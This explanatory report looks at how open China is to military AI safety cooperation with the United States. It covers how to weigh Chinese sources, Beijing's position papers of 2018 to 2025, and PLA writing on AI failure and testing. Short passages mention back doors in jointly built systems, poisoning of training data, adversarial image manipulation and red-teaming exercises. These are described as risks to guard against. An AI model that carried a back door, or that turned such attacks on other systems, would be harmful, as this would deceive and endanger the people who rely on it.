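# Chinese receptivity to military AI safety cooperation with the United States

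## What is being proposed, and whose words count as China's view?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to advising commanders and guiding weapons. The United States and China lead the world in AI. Both are putting it into their armed forces, and officials in both countries say that humans should stay in control of it. Since 2023 the two governments have talked on and off about making AI safer. Proposals for military AI range from a one-sentence statement of shared principle to visits by foreign inspectors. How much of this China would accept is disputed, partly because Chinese leaders, diplomats, officers and scholars all speak on the subject with very different levels of authority.

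### The basic ideas

Much military AI does not fire weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) cites Donovan, a product that the American company Scale AI was marketing by 2023 as "AI-powered decision-making for defense". Such software only advises people, though bad advice can still start a war. Lethal autonomous weapons, at the other extreme, select and attack targets without further human action. States disagree on their exact definition.

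Militaries test and evaluate a system before and during its use to find out whether it works reliably and safely. For example, if an army had trained a drone to recognise tanks from photographs taken in summer, its testers would fly the drone over snow, smoke and inflatable decoys, count how often it mistook a lorry for a tank, and repeat the trial after each software update. In 2019 China, the United States and 96 other countries agreed in Geneva to legally non-binding guidelines that states should fully test autonomous weapons before deploying them (Lau, *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring*).

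Human control is the requirement that a person, not a machine, makes or can stop a given military decision. The clearest case is the use of nuclear weapons, which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 should remain a human decision (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). For less destructive uses of force, it is harder to say how much control is enough. An officer who approves every missile launch has enough, but it is debatable whether an officer who watches forty drones and can call them back does.

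A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting anyone's arms. One example is the telephone line that the Chinese defence ministry and the US Secretary of Defense opened in 2008. Paul Godwin and Alice Miller wrote in China Strategic Perspectives in 2013 that the side that wanted to talk had to propose a time and a topic, and if the other side agreed, the two staffs arranged the call. Godwin and Miller doubted that a hotline that worked this way would help in a crisis.

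### Why rivals might cooperate at all

Shoker and colleagues define three dangers that even enemies share an interest in avoiding. An accident happens when an AI system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or operators use a system badly and make a tense situation worse. Unintentional conflict can follow when nobody is sure how an algorithm will behave, so that a state can no longer signal its intentions clearly. A drone that strays towards a foreign warship looks the same on radar whether an admiral sent it or its software failed. Neither government can remove that danger alone, since the outcome depends on how the other side interprets the event. As a precedent for cooperation, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues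 explain that both sides saw the benefit of avoiding an accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

The general case for confidence-building measures on AI comes largely from a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted it, and Shoker and colleagues wrote up the proceedings. The participants proposed setting up crisis hotlines, sharing incident reports, publishing descriptions of what a model can do and how it fails, watermarking AI-generated content, holding joint exercises (including attempts to break a system to find its faults), and sharing test sets and results. They argued for such measures over a treaty on practical grounds. UN talks on conventional weapons leave out software that is not obviously a weapon, whereas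 voluntary measures can cover it, need few parties, and are easy to revise or drop. They can also start small, which matters when trust is low.

Much then depends on the claim that safety and performance are separate lines of research, so that states can share the first and keep the second to themselves. Bucknall and colleagues accept this only in part. They note that some safety techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make the model more capable. Some safety tests touch on state secrets, and jointly built systems could hide a back door. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are the most promising areas for cooperation between rivals.

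The separation looks even weaker for weapons. A report that a guidance system fails in fog is safety information, but an enemy could also use it to choose what weather to attack in. No named author gave a Chinese affiliation in the workshop proceedings. The list in the proceedings is therefore evidence of what researchers at mostly American institutions would offer, and China's response has to come from Chinese sources.

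### Four steps of receptivity

Receptivity here means how far China will go with the United States, on a scale of four steps:

1. State a principle. The 2019 guidelines on autonomous weapons are an example.
2. Hold talks. Officials of the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 for a dialogue devoted to AI.
3. Exchange information. Each side might tell the other about an accident, or explain how it tests a class of system.
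4. Accept outside checks. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, with sensors of an agreed type and resolution.

Each step is harder for a government to accept than the one before. A principle commits it to little, because every government interprets the principle for itself, and talks mostly take officials' time. Sharing information may help a rival, and an inspection may reveal what the host would rather hide. A state can also be on one step for nuclear weapons and another for drones, and it can move back down. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up a line for communicating about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Until officials send messages on that line, the agreement belongs to the second step, not the third.

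### Who speaks in China

China's top authority is the leadership of the Communist Party, meaning Xi Jinping, who is general secretary of the party and president, and the handful of other senior leaders on the Politburo Standing Committee. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The commission has been in turmoil because of a purge that began in mid-2023 and peaked in January 2026 with the removal of the generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, according to China Leadership Monitor. Beijing has released so little credible information that there are many competing theories about the cause. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the purge changed anyone's views on AI.

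Two ministries make most of the public statements. The foreign ministry represents the state abroad, and its arms control department handles disarmament diplomacy, including the UN discussions on autonomous weapons. Despite its name, the defence ministry commands no troops and instead handles military diplomacy and publicity. Its spokesperson in late 2024, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, also headed its Information Office.

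The PLA has its own research bodies. Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* names the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University as China's two premier defence institutes. The academy studies doctrine, and the university teaches senior officers. Both have produced editions of *Science of Military Strategy*, the standard textbook on how China should plan and fight wars. The university's 2020 edition added material on "intelligentization", the PLA's word for the spread of AI in warfare. The National University of Defense Technology is the military's main school of science and engineering, and its researchers tend to know more about the technology than about policy.

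Outside the armed forces, two institutes matter most for this subject. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing takes part in unofficial dialogue with American scholars and retired officials.

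### Whose words weigh most

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, gave a simple rule for weighing an official comment: look at where its issuer stands in the hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) is a guide built on that rule. The fuller ranking in China Strategic Perspectives has three parallel ladders. Leaders' statements rank by the office of the speaker. On the diplomatic ladder a statement in the name of the government outranks one in the name of the foreign ministry, which in turn outranks a spokesperson's remarks. On the third ladder are the editorials and "commentator articles" of *People's Daily*, the newspaper that speaks for the party's Central Committee. Godwin and Miller designed these ladders for reading threats in a crisis, and position papers and textbooks have no place on them. Adapted to military AI, the order is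 roughly this:

| Rank | Source | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Xi's words as Chinese official media publish them; joint statements with other leaders | What the leadership has committed itself to |
| 2 | Statements and position papers in the name of the government, the foreign ministry or the Central Military Commission; *People's Daily* editorials | Settled policy |
| 3 | Spokespersons of the foreign and defence ministries | The current line, often in reply to a question |
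| 4 | Editorials in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper; textbooks of the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University | What the military teaches and promotes |
| 5 | Signed articles and remarks by individuals at PLA institutes, CICIR or CISS | What informed people think and may say aloud |
| 6 | Commentary in *Global Times* | The mood that officials tolerate |

Foreign journalists have often mistaken low-ranking sources in this hierarchy for authoritative ones. In 2016, after President-elect Donald Trump took a phone call from Taiwan's president, *The Guardian* ran a headline about China planning to take Taiwan by force, based on a *Global Times* editorial. *Global Times* belongs to *People's Daily* but is a commercial venture, and Miller denied that anything in it is authoritative in a meaningful sense.

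Texts with little official authority can still be useful. A foreign ministry paper binds China more than any engineer's article does, but we may learn far more from the article about how the PLA expects its systems to fail. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, told The China Project that even the nationalist press is useful, because it marks the limits of acceptable debate, and when censors delete a story, readers learn that its author went too far.

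The ranking applies to accounts of the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua's report, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), had a different emphasis. In its sentence on AI, Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and always keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence,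 is the Trump administration's name for AI).

Godwin and Miller treat leaders' words in Chinese media as always authoritative, because officials have vetted them, and advise caution with words that only foreign media report. Bessent's version is even less direct, because it was relayed by an American official. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but the commitment Beijing has published is broader and vaguer. The example also shows that a statement's authority depends more on the speaker than on the newspaper, since Xi's words are just as authoritative when *Global Times* prints them.

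### What published writing cannot show

The PLA debates AI mostly in secret, and the public part of that debate is shrinking. Morris (2026) reviews the remaining public sources in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*. The most authoritative edition of *Science of Military Strategy* dates from 2013, and PLA participants in an unofficial dialogue suggested to him that no new one is coming. The Central Military Commission issued guidelines on joint operations in 2020 but did not release the full text. *China Military Science*, a leading journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, appears to have stopped public distribution. Analysts studying what PLA planners now think about AI therefore rely on old textbooks and on newspaper articles that Morris finds either unspecific or full of political jargon.

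Chinese authors also withhold some information. In February 2025 China's internet regulator released rules against publishing undisclosed military information online, including information about the development and testing of weapons. If Chinese writers report few failed trials of military AI, there may have been few, or the rules may have kept writers from reporting them. Peter Mattis, whom Andrew Erickson quotes in *Observations on PLA Studies*, warns that the PLA publications that do appear are not always accurate or up to date, and that a reader has to check each author's affiliation before giving an article any weight.

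Finally, some texts are written for foreign readers. Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's MND Websites* (2025) quotes the defence ministry as saying that its website should display "the good image of the Chinese military". At least one of the ministry's English releases, *Defense Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Recent Media Queries Concerning the Military* (2024), opens with a note that the English is for reference and the Chinese text prevails. In FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011), a witness urged analysts to ask what the authorities are trying to achieve whenever they say different things at home and abroad. A statement about human control that officials make in Geneva is therefore better evidence of China's view if PLA instructors teach the same thing to their own officers in Chinese.

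Foreign studies of Chinese views can mislead because of how they select statements. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by experts and officials of both countries and found shared worries about AI systems that escape human control. They say that they looked for statements acknowledging such risks and left military applications to later work. Such a collection can show that a view exists in China, but not how many people hold it or whether military commanders are among them.

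### Timeline

Most of these dates come from The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* and from Lau, Bucknall and colleagues.

- 2019: China, the United States and 96 other countries agree in Geneva on non-binding guidelines for lethal autonomous weapons.
- 2023: The Hague hosts the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States launches its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.
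- November 2023: Biden and Xi meet in San Francisco and affirm the need to address the risks of advanced AI.
- May 2024: US and Chinese officials hold a dialogue on AI in Geneva.
- 2024: Seoul hosts the second REAIM summit.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 2026: A Coruña, in Spain, hosts the third REAIM summit.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
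- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree to set up the AI incident channel.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- December 2026: Expected date of a further Trump–Xi meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami.

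## What has Beijing officially said about the safety of military AI?

China has set out its policy on military AI mainly in four texts: a position paper on lethal autonomous weapons (April 2018), a position paper on military AI (December 2021), a working paper on autonomous weapons (2022) and a white paper on arms control (November 2025). The government or its delegation to UN talks issued all four, so they are good evidence of settled policy. In each, China favours human control of weapons. It has written far less about how a military should check whether an AI system works.

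### The 2018 position on autonomous weapons

China developed its position at talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty's members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014, and *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) counted 84 countries at the April 2018 meeting.

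In a 2016 position paper, China supported a legally binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons, similar to the existing one on blinding lasers. Its April 2018 position paper did not repeat that support (Kania (2018), *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). China instead asked states to consider how general legal norms apply to these weapons, and it defined them by five features so extreme that few real weapons have them all. It used the same five features again in 2022, and the test below goes through them.

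China wrote in 2018 that human-machine interaction helps prevent indiscriminate killing by weapons that have escaped their operators' control. It raised the problem of telling soldiers from civilians, and urged all countries to take precautions and not to use such weapons indiscriminately against civilians. It also opposed basing the talks on any assumption that might hold back AI development. Kania quotes no passage on testing, reliability or operator training.

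On 13 April, a few days after releasing the paper, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a new protocol after all, to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban would cover only use. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020), a coalition that wants a full ban, listed China among 30 countries calling for one, but with an asterisk explaining that China did not mean development or production. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms.

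### Opposing use and opposing development

A state that accepts a ban on using a weapon in war may still design, build, test and stockpile it. A ban on development would stop the work before the weapon exists. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but governments could still make them, and several built up large stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further by banning states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The protocol on blinding lasers, which China took as its model, bans the use and transfer of those lasers but not their development.

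So the air force's contest did not contradict what the delegation had said in Geneva. But it shows that a ban on use would do little to reassure a rival. Suppose a navy builds a drone boat that can be set either to wait for an officer to approve each shot or to fire by itself. A ban on use allows the navy to install both settings as long as the second stays off in war. No foreign government can see which setting is on, and after an attack the only record of whether an officer approved the shot is in the attacker's own computers, so a careful rival would plan for a boat that fires by itself.

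A ban on development has its own difficulties, because much of the software that guides weapons also guides delivery drones. China made a similar argument in 2022, warning that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and their right to use the technology peacefully. It had still gone further towards a ban than the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom, which Kania says had rejected such proposals outright.

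### The 2021 position paper

In December 2021, China submitted its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* to a CCW review conference, widening the subject from autonomous weapons to all military uses of AI. The paper has eight short paragraphs of requests, on matters from strategic security to aid for developing countries, and three of them contain most of the material on safety.

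China says relevant weapon systems "must be under human control", but it asks states only to make efforts to ensure that a human can suspend them at any time. It also says countries should keep improving the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI and get better at assessing it. They should give operators the necessary training, hold humans ultimately responsible, and avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences. This last point comes closest to a rule about testing, since a state can hardly know whether a system is ready without testing it.

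But China did not say what those trials should consist of, how often a system may fail before it counts as unreliable, or who should see the results. Nor did it mention nuclear weapons or propose that states report accidents to one another. It also did not define which weapon systems are "relevant". For example, software might rank a hundred buildings as targets for an officer who has twenty seconds to approve each strike. The missile is under human control because the officer orders the launch, but it is much less clear whether the decision is too, and the paper gives no way to settle this.

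Part of the paper is about power between states more than safety. China asked countries, "especially major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and never to use it to start a war or pursue hegemony. Chinese officials usually mean the United States when they complain about hegemony. An American negotiator could agree with every line on reliability and training and still refuse to sign a text containing that passage.

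### The "unacceptable weapons" test of 2022

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is the most specific of the four texts. It proposes sorting autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. A weapon is clearly unacceptable if it has all five features the paper lists. A loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, shows how demanding this test is. An army might build one that finds enemy radars by their signals and attacks them without human approval, but that its crew can call back until the last moment.

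| Feature | What China means by it | Does the recallable munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive to kill, and the means to deliver it | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No: it picks the radar itself, but the crew can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | Once it has started, nobody can stop it | No: the crew can recall it |
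| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, the scenario or the target | No: it looks only for radars |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected | No: its software does not change in flight |

The munition has one of the five features. If the army removes the radio link, so that nobody can recall the munition after launch, it has three. If the army then reprograms it to attack anything that moves, it has four, but to meet the test it would also have to learn new abilities in flight. Hardly any commanders would want such a weapon, because it might attack their own troops. Existing law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so the ban would cover weapons that nobody could lawfully use.

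China described the list as "not limited to" these five features. If a weapon must have every listed feature to be banned, each addition narrows the ban, even though a longer list may sound stricter. In 2022 Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, which could leave room for autonomous weapons that do not kill, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. China's paper partly addresses this concern by arguing that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons and that talks that strayed from lethality would not be fair or objective.

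It is less clear how China would treat weapons that fall between the two categories. China says an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, humans must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war. The munition without a radio link does not meet that description, but it is not unacceptable either. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako takes the lenient view that China would permit any weapon that lacks at least one of the five features, as long as humans are "appropriately" involved. On a stricter reading, every weapon a state fields must meet the description of an acceptable one. A munition that humans must be able to suspend "at any time" would then have to abandon its attack whenever jamming cut its radio link, so it would be of little use against an enemy with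 good jammers. China did not choose between the readings, but it did ask states to take account of "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" when they regulate acceptable weapons, which suggests that it would not insist on the strict one.

The 2022 paper was still an advance on China's 2018 position, which used the five features to define lethal autonomous weapons as a whole. Under that definition, our recallable munition was not an autonomous weapon and needed no special rules. The 2022 paper classed it as an autonomous weapon that a state ought to regulate. The PLA's dictionary of military terms had used a broader concept since 2011. Kania quotes its definition of an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, which would cover the munition whether or not it could be recalled.

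China also went further on training than it had the year before, saying that both developers and users of autonomous weapons must receive "comprehensive and systematic training". It encouraged more specific criteria for evaluating autonomy and evolution, which would help states categorize a weapon but would not measure whether it hits the right target in conditions such as rain. It said acceptable weapons should be secure, credible and reliable, and that each country would decide how to make them so.

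### The white paper of 2025

China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* on 27 November 2025. As the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* points out, China had issued white papers on arms control in 1995 and 2005, and the new one added a full chapter on emerging fields, including outer space, cyberspace and AI. Military AI is therefore now part of China's general arms control policy, alongside nuclear weapons and landmines.

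The section on military AI has three paragraphs after its introduction. China repeated that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, this time "to prevent unauthorized actions", and that humans must take ultimate responsibility. It also said that human beings, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war. That statement resembles Mao Zedong's 1938 line that people, not things, are decisive. Mao was writing about morale and mobilisation, so the statement is a weak basis for a safety rule.

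The new material is about managing risk. China "highlights the necessity to establish a quality control system and risk response mechanism" and says it is strengthening education in military ethics and security related to AI. Quality control in any weapons factory involves testing, so this is the closest the white paper comes to discussing testing. But the wording does not make clear whether the PLA already has such a system, which weapons it would cover, or whether it would apply after delivery, when software updates can introduce new faults. The section does not mention operator training. It also drops the five features of 2022 and the demand that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time. These omissions probably do not signal a change of policy, since Mako found the five-part test unchanged in China's statements to the Geneva talks during 2025.

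China made these commitments while defending its own military AI programme. In one sentence, it denied taking part in any AI arms race and said that it "advances its military intelligence" in line with worldwide military trends and its own needs. "Intelligence" here probably means "intelligentization", the military's adoption of AI, rather than spying. An American official might well describe the Pentagon's programme in similar terms.

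China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's members has the same date as the white paper and covers military AI in a single paragraph, in which China asks states to respect international law and minimise collateral casualties. Another 2025 text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses vocabulary that had settled by then, describing the goal as AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable" and repeating the words "people-centered".

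### Has China offered to test weapons with anyone?

The papers of 2021 and 2022, the white paper's section on military AI and the working paper of November 2025 contain no offer of joint testing or an exchange of test methods with another state. Neither does the 2018 material that Kania quotes.

China came closest to endorsing cooperation on military AI safety in 2022, when it supported exchanges and cooperation on reducing the risks of acceptable weapons "through case studies, scenario workshop, practice exchanges, etc." It addressed this statement to all parties, not specifically to the United States. In a scenario workshop, officers from two countries might work through an invented incident, such as a drone losing contact with its base over the Taiwan Strait, and discuss whom each side would call. They could do that without revealing anything about a real drone. To exchange test methods,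 they would have to explain how many flights they require before approving a drone, in what weather, and how many failures they tolerate. "Practice exchanges" could include test methods, but a Chinese official could just as easily say that it does not.

China's other offers are less substantial. In 2021 it called for policy dialogue to build understanding and coordinate rules. In November 2025 it supported "information exchange and experience sharing in policy and law enforcement" in the CCW's discussions, but that passage is about conventional weapons in general. On the four-step scale, China has mostly stated principles and welcomed talks, and its statements include one sentence that could support an exchange of information.

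China can be specific about such exchanges when it wants to be. The white paper from China's State Council Information Office cites an agreement with Russia to notify each other of missile launches, advance notice to other countries of an intercontinental missile test in September 2024, and warnings about spacecraft that might collide or fall back to earth. It lists nothing comparable for AI. Information about a missile launch is easier to share because a rival's satellites will detect the launch anyway, whereas outsiders can't see a failed software trial.

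China is party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review whether each new weapon would be lawful to use. Mako finds that Beijing reveals very little about these reviews, and that other major powers also reveal little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

### The defence ministry on American military AI

On 11 March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, took a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. He replied that human primacy must be upheld and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, to avoid "technological runaway" (China Daily (2026)). The question followed a dispute in which the Pentagon blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing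 to let the military use its Claude model for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare, according to The Express Tribune's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026).

Jiang also objected to letting AI "affect war decisions", which he thought would weaken ethical restraints and accountability, and warned that the world of *The Terminator* could one day come true (TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*). He opposed using AI to achieve absolute military dominance or undermine other countries' sovereignty (The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*), repeating the 2021 position paper almost point by point.

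Jiang's remark about war decisions is the most interesting part, because China's formal texts attach human control to weapon systems and barely cover software that advises commanders. The remark is also awkward for the PLA, which was pursuing AI support for command decisions by 2018, according to Kania. But a spokesperson's criticism of American conduct does not commit China to the same limits, and Jiang spoke when the Pentagon was easy to criticize. His words would be stronger evidence of a Chinese rule if the ministry applied them to Chinese forces.

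Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting on 15 June 2026 that military AI had become an irreversible trend and that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. The summary in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) mentions neither the United States nor testing.

### Evasion or groundwork?

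Many Western readers think that China keeps these texts vague so that they bind no one. An article on the technology site The Next Web, *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), called that year's position paper "gibberish". Kania, more carefully, suggested that ambiguity might let China stay free to build autonomous weapons while publicly siding with the countries that want a ban, and that Beijing might hope to put pressure on democracies, whose voters care more about the issue. PLA doctrine on "legal warfare" treats law as a means of restricting an adversary. Mako adds that China supports a binding agreement only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope, and that China's own narrow test helps to keep them from agreeing.

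One argument for treating the texts as groundwork is that China's 2022 paper proposed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, the same approach that delegations in Geneva were converging on that year, as Reaching Critical Will recorded. China drew the line between the two categories where it suits China, but negotiators can move a line more easily than they can invent a framework. Another argument is that the sentence about relevant weapon systems being under human control recurs nearly word for word in the position paper, the white paper, Jiang's answer and Shen's speech, so China would find it embarrassing to disown.

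There is also reason to think that the PLA means this part. Kania, though suspicious of the diplomacy, doubted that the PLA would release fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Its command culture is highly centralised, and because it hesitates to give its own officers much independence, it is unlikely to give machines more. She made this argument in 2018, when the technology was much weaker, and it is better evidence that someone at the top would keep control than that anyone would carefully approve each strike.

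The sceptics have the stronger case on limits to weapons. None of the four texts would clearly oblige the PLA to give up a weapon it might want, and the five-part test looks designed to avoid such an obligation. This does not prove bad faith, because all parties have reason to use vague language in talks that run on consensus, and official texts are poor evidence of motive.

Some of Beijing's language is precise enough for others to ask specific questions about it, which matters for safety cooperation. In papers from 2021 and 2022, China called for operators to be able to stop a weapon, an ability that engineers can measure. An American official could quote those papers and ask how the PLA checks this ability, what happens when the link fails, and how it trains operators. It would be harder to ask how often a Chinese system mistakes a bus for a tank, because Beijing has said only that weapons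 should be reliable and has never published a standard for reliability.

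## What do Chinese military writers say about AI failure and testing?

Several studies document in detail that Chinese military writers worry about AI failing. There is decent evidence that Chinese defence specialists want China to test AI better, though most of that evidence comes from articles published between 2020 and 2022. Almost nothing in PLA writing suggests a wish to work with Americans on this.

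### Intelligentized warfare

In 2020 Xi Jinping summarised the PLA's modernisation as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American think tank RAND, explains the sequence. Mechanization gives the PLA enough modern weapons. Informatization links the weapons and turns what they detect into digital data. Intelligentization uses AI to sort the data, automate the weapons and speed up decisions. The PLA expects to fight "intelligentized warfare" once armies have done this. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that by mid-2024 the PLA had released no official guidance on how it would fight such a war.

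Much of AI's appeal to PLA writers is speed. They want to shorten the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and the "OODA loop", an American term for the cycle in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District wrote in 2024 that intelligent systems would shorten the loop and enable "instant kills". Wang and colleagues found that *PLA Daily* ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen kill chains between January 2024 and July 2025. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) cites a March 2026 article in the journal *Command Control & Simulation* that gives AI a part in all four stages of the loop, including the decision.

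This emphasis on speed works against human checks even if nobody intends to remove them. Suppose a unit needs ten minutes to find a ship and plan a strike, and an officer then takes two minutes to compare the target with other reports. The check takes up a sixth of the total time. If AI cuts the finding and planning to twenty seconds, the check takes up six-sevenths of the total, and a commander who wants to be faster has little else to cut. The officer may still have the authority to reject the strike but not enough time to judge whether he should.

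Some Chinese authors in Bresnick's sample warn of automation bias, people's tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends, and Yuan reports fears that having less time to decide will lead to miscalculation in a nuclear crisis. But the authors in Bresnick's sample also argue that the PLA will need AI to cope with the speed and confusion that AI brings to the battlefield. If both China and the United States think this way, each has a reason to keep cutting the time it takes to make decisions.

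### What the studies looked at

Four studies provide most of the evidence. Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides a useful baseline from before the latest generation of AI models. Wang and colleagues cover the following years. Yuan wrote a policy brief on AI and nuclear forces for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group in Seoul that works to reduce nuclear risks. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, examines how far the United States shapes Chinese thinking on military AI. Two of the four studies use articles from the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database.

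| Study | Chinese texts | Dates of the texts | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140 academic articles, over 800,000 characters in all | 1988–2022 | Every CNKI article with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of which he studied closely | 2020–2022 | CNKI titles and abstracts with pairs of terms such as "weapon" and "artificial intelligence"; the 59 discuss obstacles |
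| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal articles and news pieces | January 2024–July 2025 | 16 journals in which PLA-affiliated researchers often publish, and keyword searches of news media |
| Yuan | Articles, reports and official statements | Mostly 2018–2026 | Yuan's own selection |

Two of the studies appear to reach different conclusions. The Lancaster study finds that the 140 articles overwhelmingly urge China to hurry and that caution is rare. Its main exception is a 2022 article in *Military Digest* by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI on the basis of vague hopes could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Bresnick, who also read articles from 2022, found doubts about AI on almost every technical subject he examined.

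The difference comes partly from the samples. Bresnick chose his 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, though they still make up 45% of the 130 he read. His search terms also included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which favored authors who think about how wars start. But the findings are compatible, because an engineer can believe both that today's AI is unreliable and that China must build it quickly. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University made both points in 2016, warning against being eager for quick success and then writing of intelligentization, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up".

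Of the 59 papers Bresnick reviewed, 20 came from the PLA or its universities and academies, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities. The other 11 had authors at other companies or a ministry, or gave no affiliation. It is therefore fair to call the group "Chinese defence experts", but not "the PLA". Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence the military.

### How they expect AI to fail

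Bresnick found complaints about a shortage of good data, as did Wang and colleagues. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has no recent combat data with which to train intelligent weapons. Some of the writers Bresnick read say that exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, and that even battle data would be hard to label correctly, because an enemy tries to mislead whoever collects it. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military records some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. The later articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed report the same shortage for underwater operations, where sensors work poorly, and for complex air combat.

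One popular remedy is synthetic data generated by simulation. A simulator can produce thousands of air battles overnight, but its enemy pilots will do only what its designers thought of. Software trained on those battles could pass every simulated test and still fail against a real pilot who does something else.

Opacity is another common concern. A neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, may label a radar contact as a destroyer without giving the operator a reason he can check. Several writers in Bresnick's sample call this a "black box" and doubt that soldiers will trust such a system. Some add that AI cannot make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants, and there are warnings of civilian deaths and of weapons attacking their own side. The topic still comes up. Yuan cites "Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain: Key Applications and Prospects",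 an August 2025 article in the journal *National Defense Technology*, in a passage on the black box and the ethical and legal questions that PLA analysts raise.

PLA writers worry a great deal about deception. An enemy might contaminate a system's training data, or alter an image slightly so that the system misreads it. In 2024, Zeng and Li (quoted by Wang and colleagues) expected fake signals, maps and videos to deceive PLA systems, so that AI would "change the nature of the fog of war" instead of lifting it. In 2025, researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University worried about attacks on the computing centres and power plants that the software depends on.

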